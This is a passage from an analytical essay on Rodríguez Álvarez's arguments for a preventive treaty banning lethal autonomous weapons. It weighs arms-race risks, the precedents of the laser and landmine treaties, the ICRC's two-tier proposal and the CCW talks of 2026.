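Rodríguez Álvarez wrote in 2022 that the Red Cross had counted about 130 autonomous weapon systems in 2018 and that other counts came close to 300. Both figures appear in chapter II of the 2019 book, with a footnote citing a 2016 work by Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics. That work predates the 2018 count, so neither text gives a usable source for the figure of 130. Two pages later, the book attributes a count of 256 systems to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, and cites the same work by Roff. The figures of 256 and "three hundred" probably come from the same list, with the number rounded up in the second case.

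The totals include semi-autonomous weapons such as the Patriot and the Reaper, so they are not counts of killer robots. They show only that automated functions are common in modern arsenals. If armies already had 300 kinds of killer robot, a ban could hardly be preventive, and the totals would weaken Rodríguez Álvarez's case.

### The arms race

Rodríguez Álvarez expects autonomous weapons to make wars escalate faster. In *Tecnología y deshumanización* (2020), he and Martínez Quirante argue that these weapons would fight too fast for humans to supervise, which would make truces harder to reach.

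If two navies have armed drones that must wait for an officer's approval, and one removes the wait to save thirty seconds, the other has to follow or lose its drones while the officer is still reading the message. If a drone then mistakes a turn for an attack and fires, the other side's drones fire back, and ships are sinking before either government knows the fighting has begun. In 2022 Rodríguez Álvarez added that designers can have a reason to leave the human out even without a rival, because radio cannot reach a submarine at some depths or keep up with some hypersonic weapons.

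This is the best part of his argument about security, because it holds even if every weapon performs as its makers intended. In chapter III he recalls how automated sales orders worsened the financial crisis of 2008. Nobody can suspend a battle between two navies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading. The danger is greatest in a tense peace, when a mistake could start a war, and much smaller when a drone attacks a tank in a war that has been going on for years.

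He is more tentative about deterrence. Fear of mutual destruction prevented nuclear war, he writes in chapter III, but nothing guarantees that it will work again with autonomous weapons. That seems right. Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who attacked and on a retaliation too terrible to risk, and a swarm of small drones may neither reveal the attacker nor threaten that much destruction. But because such drones are less destructive, a failure of deterrence would usually be less catastrophic, unless states connect autonomous systems to nuclear weapons, which he also fears. In 2022 he wrote that even if deterrence worked, the great powers would fight through proxies, and civilians elsewhere would suffer.

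His evidence that an arms race has already begun is mixed. Chapter II reports that China carried out about 200 laboratory simulations of nuclear explosions between 2014 and 2018, against 50 by the United States, but this is evidence about nuclear weapons, not autonomous ones. The same chapter quotes Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who complains of a growing tendency to hype AI as an arms race and warns that this could distort policy. The authors agree with her but describe an arms race themselves a few pages later. A campaigner who says that rivals are racing ahead may persuade a defence minister to develop autonomous weapons faster.

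The predictions about who will get the weapons are also in tension. The 2020 text predicts an unbridgeable gap between the superpowers and everyone else, and so rejects any arrangement like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets some states keep what it denies to others. Chapter II warns that the technology could reach terrorist organisations, and quotes the writer David Hambling, who thinks anybody could build small military drones for $1,000 with smartphone parts. Both predictions may come true, the first for submarines and the second for small drones. A treaty would help less with the second, since armed groups don't sign treaties and governments can't ban smartphones. It could still stop states from developing the targeting software and supplying it to their proxies.

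### Drones as handguns

In chapter IV of the 2019 book, Martínez-Quirante, who has also written on gun law, argues that tiny armed drones could become the new handguns. Americans own some 300 million firearms, which by her figures kill about 30,000 people a year, and she imagines 300 million armed drones in their place, each able to decide whom to shoot. She fears that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, would make the drones hard to prohibit, and that people in other countries would then want their own. Rodríguez Álvarez shared the idea in the 2020 article, which calls pocket drones the most disturbing danger of all.

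Martínez-Quirante reads the Second Amendment very broadly. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), one of the judgments she relies on, the Supreme Court accepted that governments may prohibit "dangerous and unusual" weapons, and she also reports that a federal judge upheld a ban on assault rifles in Massachusetts in 2018. The forecast also has little to do with the talks in Geneva, which concern the conduct of war. If private killer drones appear, governments will need criminal law and controls on sales, and they could adopt both without waiting for a treaty.

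### Is it too late to prevent them?

Brunet's 2025 survey of robotic systems in current wars lists large drones that are ready to attack without human intervention, loitering munitions such as the Harop and the American Switchblade, and drone swarms. He notes "decreased human control" for the loitering munitions and the swarms. The survey should be read with some care, since it lists the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, as German. It also describes what the machines can do but doesn't show that an army has let them do it.

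The war in Ukraine shows how small the step is to drones that choose their own targets. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so by 2025 both armies were using drones that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and finish the attack alone. By the test in the 2019 book, a person still controls validation but may no longer be able to call off the execution. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. This is an enemy's account of what the drone can do, and it doesn't establish how often the drone has killed anyone unsupervised. But once a drone can recognise a truck and steer into it, letting it attack without waiting for a pilot's choice is largely a matter of software.

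A ban on all weapons that choose their own targets would no longer be preventive, because the Harpy has been used to attack radars since the 1990s. A treaty on machines that seek out and kill people without supervision could probably still come before their general use, though not long before. A late treaty would still have value. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after armies had laid them for decades. But waiting makes negotiation harder, since generals give up a weapon more readily before they have built their plans around it.

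### If rivals build them anyway

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea maintain that existing rules are enough and that new bans would hamper innovation and weaken their strategic advantages, according to Telos' *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas* (2025). That argument sounds self-interested, but a smaller country could make a stronger one. If its larger neighbour jams every radio link, drones that need a pilot will crash, and autonomous drones may be its only way to hold the front. If its government gave them up on principle while the neighbour kept them, its own soldiers would suffer for it.

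The fear of falling behind is a strong argument against giving up the weapons alone, but Rodríguez Álvarez wants a treaty that binds everyone, which is meant to relieve that fear. A rival that signs and then cheats is a harder problem. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs human permission to attack, and its owner could change that setting the night before an attack. The inspectors whom he and Martínez-Quirante would place in AI research centres would not catch the change.

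How much a state would gain by cheating depends on what the treaty forbids. A state that had given up its automatic missile defences could lose a ship in seconds, but one that kept those defences and gave up only machines that find and attack people would take a much smaller risk.

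## Ban or regulation in the treaty negotiations

Rodríguez Álvarez wants states to prohibit killer robots before they cause a massacre, even though no one yet knows how much harm they would do. He relies on the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

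The Rio version of the precautionary principle only bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. It doesn't specify which measure they should take, so it supports a limit on how long a weapon may search for targets as well as it supports a ban. In 2019, Rodríguez Álvarez demanded that research stop until its ethical implications are clear. This is a much stronger demand, because developers would have to show that a weapon is acceptable before they build it. But if Ronald Arkin is right that robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban could lead to more deaths, and a cautious government could just as easily favour the robots.

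The better reason for acting early is that a mistaken ban is easier to correct than a mistaken permission. States can amend the treaty if a banned weapon turns out to be safer than soldiers, but if they permit a weapon that turns out to be dangerous, they have to take it away from armies that rely on it and from anyone who has copied the software. This reasoning is strong for small drones and fairly weak for a ship's anti-missile gun, which armed groups are unlikely to copy.

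### Lasers and landmines

In 2022 Rodríguez Álvarez wrote that the United States, Russia and China had blocked the treaty talks for almost two years. He feared that the deadlock would tempt governments to give up on a ban and instead write tactical and operational rules for autonomous weapons, which would amount to accepting them.

The usual precedent for a preventive ban is Protocol IV to the CCW, which countries adopted in 1995 to prohibit blinding lasers. China had already put a portable one on sale, but no army had used such weapons widely. The protocol supports acting early, but not Rodríguez Álvarez's warning, because it combines a ban with an operating rule that nobody reads as permission to blind people. It forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, provided they take all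 feasible precautions against blinding anyone permanently. The protocol is narrower than the treaty he wants, since it doesn't prohibit research or development.

Blinding lasers were also easy to give up because armies kept every other use of the technology and lawyers could define the prohibited weapon in a sentence. Armies would lose far more by giving up drones that can fight without a radio link.

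Landmines better support his warning that rules on their own can become a substitute for prohibition. In 1980 states agreed on rules for laying mines, and in 1996 they tightened them, requiring anti-personnel mines to be detectable and either fenced in or self-destructing. Campaigners thought this inadequate, and their disappointment helped bring about a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which 122 states signed in Ottawa in December 1997. But the United States, Russia, China and India never joined the ban and still follow the 1996 rules, which give them a lawful way to keep their mines. The laser protocol suggests that rules do no such harm when they accompany a ban.

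States can also withdraw from a ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. States that fear an attack would have the same reason to leave a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Is existing law enough?

ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia, among others, oppose new binding rules because they think existing law is enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting held that September. The Russian delegate saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The American delegate asked for several more years of work on how existing rules apply,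 with states voluntarily sharing information about their own practices.

But existing law isn't the same for every state. On the last day of the expert group's September session, according to a UN transcript, Turkey said that it has not joined Additional Protocol I and would therefore interpret the group's text on legal reviews only in line with its own obligations. The United States, India and Israel haven't joined the protocol either. If each government also decides for itself what human control means, existing law leaves the main question to the armies that want the weapons.

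Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, accept that the weapons need more detailed standards but oppose a ban. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they argue that automation will advance in small steps, so no clear line will separate a permitted weapon from a prohibited one. They add that a ban could deprive civilians of the protection more precise weapons might offer, and that some states would ignore it. They would rather let governments develop common standards gradually, starting with each government's own policies.

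They were right about the small steps, as the drones in Ukraine show. But anyone who writes a standard for human control also has to decide at which step a person loses control, so gradual standards don't avoid the problem. Human Rights Watch's *Construyendo el caso* answers 16 objections to a preventive ban and insists on a legally binding prohibition. Singapore made a more practical objection in September 2026. It shares the hope for binding rules, but argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons didn't join.

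### The Red Cross and the two-tier approach

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules without a complete ban. Its *Una oportunidad única para prevenir el desarrollo de armas autónomas inaceptables* (2026) proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that attack people directly. States would restrict the others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. For example, an army could keep a weapon that attacks radars, but might have to limit its use to a small area for an hour. The ICRC adds that clear rules would spare manufacturers expensive redesigns, and it cites the laser protocol as proof that preventive law can work.

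The ICRC's proposal is closer to Rodríguez Álvarez's position than the phrase "not a ban" suggests. It would prohibit all killer robots, because they attack people. His complete ban would mainly extend the prohibition to weapons aimed at objects, such as the Harpy.

Governments also use the two-tier label for much weaker proposals. Under the GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft the experts were negotiating, states would have refrained from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. That would have excluded very little. A drone that hunts people, which the ICRC's proposal would prohibit, would have passed because its maker could say that an army might lawfully release it over a desert where only enemy soldiers are present.

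### Has Rodríguez Álvarez changed his mind?

In chapter III of the 2019 book, Rodríguez-Álvarez quotes, without objecting, a passage from *The Economist* that favours a code of conduct. Three years later, he warned against operating rules of this kind.

Even the 2022 article allows some regulation. Rodríguez Álvarez quotes with approval ICRAC's 2009 founding statement, which proposed banning armed autonomous systems and limiting the range and weapons of remotely operated ones. These limits are consistent with his warning because they apply only to machines that people control.

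His report with Pere Brunet Crosa is dated 22 October 2025, and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists it as commissioned work. At the time, he and Roser Martínez Quirante were leading a project under the Stop Killer Robots campaign's 2025 grant round. According to its subtitle, the report presents arguments for a binding treaty. The campaign also wanted a binding treaty, but one with regulations as well as prohibitions. A month before the report, the campaign had welcomed what it saw as agreement among states on this two-tier approach, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*.

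Less than five months after the report, he helped prepare ICRAC's proposals in Geneva, which combined a prohibition with positive obligations. The proposals don't seem to reflect a change in his view, because ICRAC spoke as a group and presented them as a minimum, which its members could accept while hoping for a complete ban. His tactics have changed, however. In 2022 he treated operating rules as a form of surrender, but in 2026 he helped promote some. The two positions are consistent if he objects only to rules that replace a ban, but the 2022 article doesn't make that distinction.

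His own contribution in Geneva was about democracy. According to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, he argued that automating critical military functions could alter the balance between institutions, citizens and the armed forces, and that citizens should be able to audit these systems and take part in governing them. Using drones instead of conscripts, for instance, removes the chance that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd of their neighbours. This is a good argument for a ban, but the CCW is a poor place to pursue it because the convention deals with armed conflict, not with how a government polices its own streets.

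### The text of September 2026

The expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. States had asked it to formulate the elements of an instrument without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. On 4 September 2026, it adopted by consensus a report that included the first description of lethal autonomous weapons its members had agreed on.

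The description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. In den Bosch explained that a weapon falls outside the description if it engages only a particular enemy formation picked by the people planning the attack. It falls inside if the planners name a class of targets and the weapon selects which of them to attack. The Harpy would therefore seem to count as autonomous, as would the Phalanx gun, despite its defensive purpose.

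Such a broad description makes a two-tier treaty more likely. Few navies would agree to ban everything it covers, so negotiators will have to decide which weapons to prohibit and which to restrict.

Many delegations disliked the cuts the group had made to reach consensus. Brazil complained that reliability, predictability and traceability, which had appeared in every earlier draft, were gone and that the language on prohibitions was weaker. It also regretted the omission of the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria blamed a few delegations for last-minute changes. Cuba regretted that the text no longer included ethical considerations or meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life. In the headline of *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, Morales (2026) likewise charges the UN with defining the weapons while diluting control over them.

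The complaint is largely justified. Italy described human control under the text as direct or indirect, and Turkey declared that the text did not require constant direct control at every phase. An army could argue that choosing an area and a type of target before launch is indirect control. The Harpy would meet the requirement under that reading, although it fails the test that Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez proposed in 2019. The text does require control and human judgement, however, and it includes measures to reduce risks. In den Bosch also stressed that users must be able to understand a weapon's expected effects, so the group hadn't abandoned predictability altogether.

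The deletions matter especially for Rodríguez Álvarez's legal argument, which relies largely on predictability and traceability. A state could have cited the earlier wording to demand evidence of both before it accepted a weapon, and the final wording gives it less support for that demand.

### Spain and the decision of November 2026

Spain was more satisfied. It welcomed the text's description of the weapons, its passages on human control and its structure of prohibitions and regulations, which the Spanish delegate said had been a priority for Spain from the beginning. Cuba complained that the same text lacked a two-tier approach. The two countries probably disagree about what counts as a prohibition. The text affirms humanitarian law and its prohibitions, which may be enough for Spain, but Cuba wants new ones.

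Spain wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to its own statement. That statement is better evidence of its policy than Telos, which lists Spain with Austria, Mexico and Ireland among the states demanding a preventive ban. In September, Spain asked only for the best possible mandate within the CCW, whereas Austria, Brazil and Mexico asked for negotiations. In 2022, Rodríguez Álvarez wrote that the Spanish campaign was trying to get the country to take a position in the international talks. Spain now has a position, but it falls well short of the preventive ban he supports.

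Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to begin, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 by the following August. Before the CCW's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations.

The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with states agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but not committing themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted a binding agreement, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer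 Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

The decision is a small advance, because the experts must now work towards an accord and have a date for it. The main obstacle is still that the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Turkey has already said that the group's work should not serve as a step towards such a protocol.

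The 100 or so countries could write their own treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1997, and restore what they lost in September. Some governments that want binding rules are reluctant. South Africa, which asked for a negotiating mandate, warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. A separate treaty could prohibit much more, but Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out, so it would mostly bind armies with few autonomous weapons.
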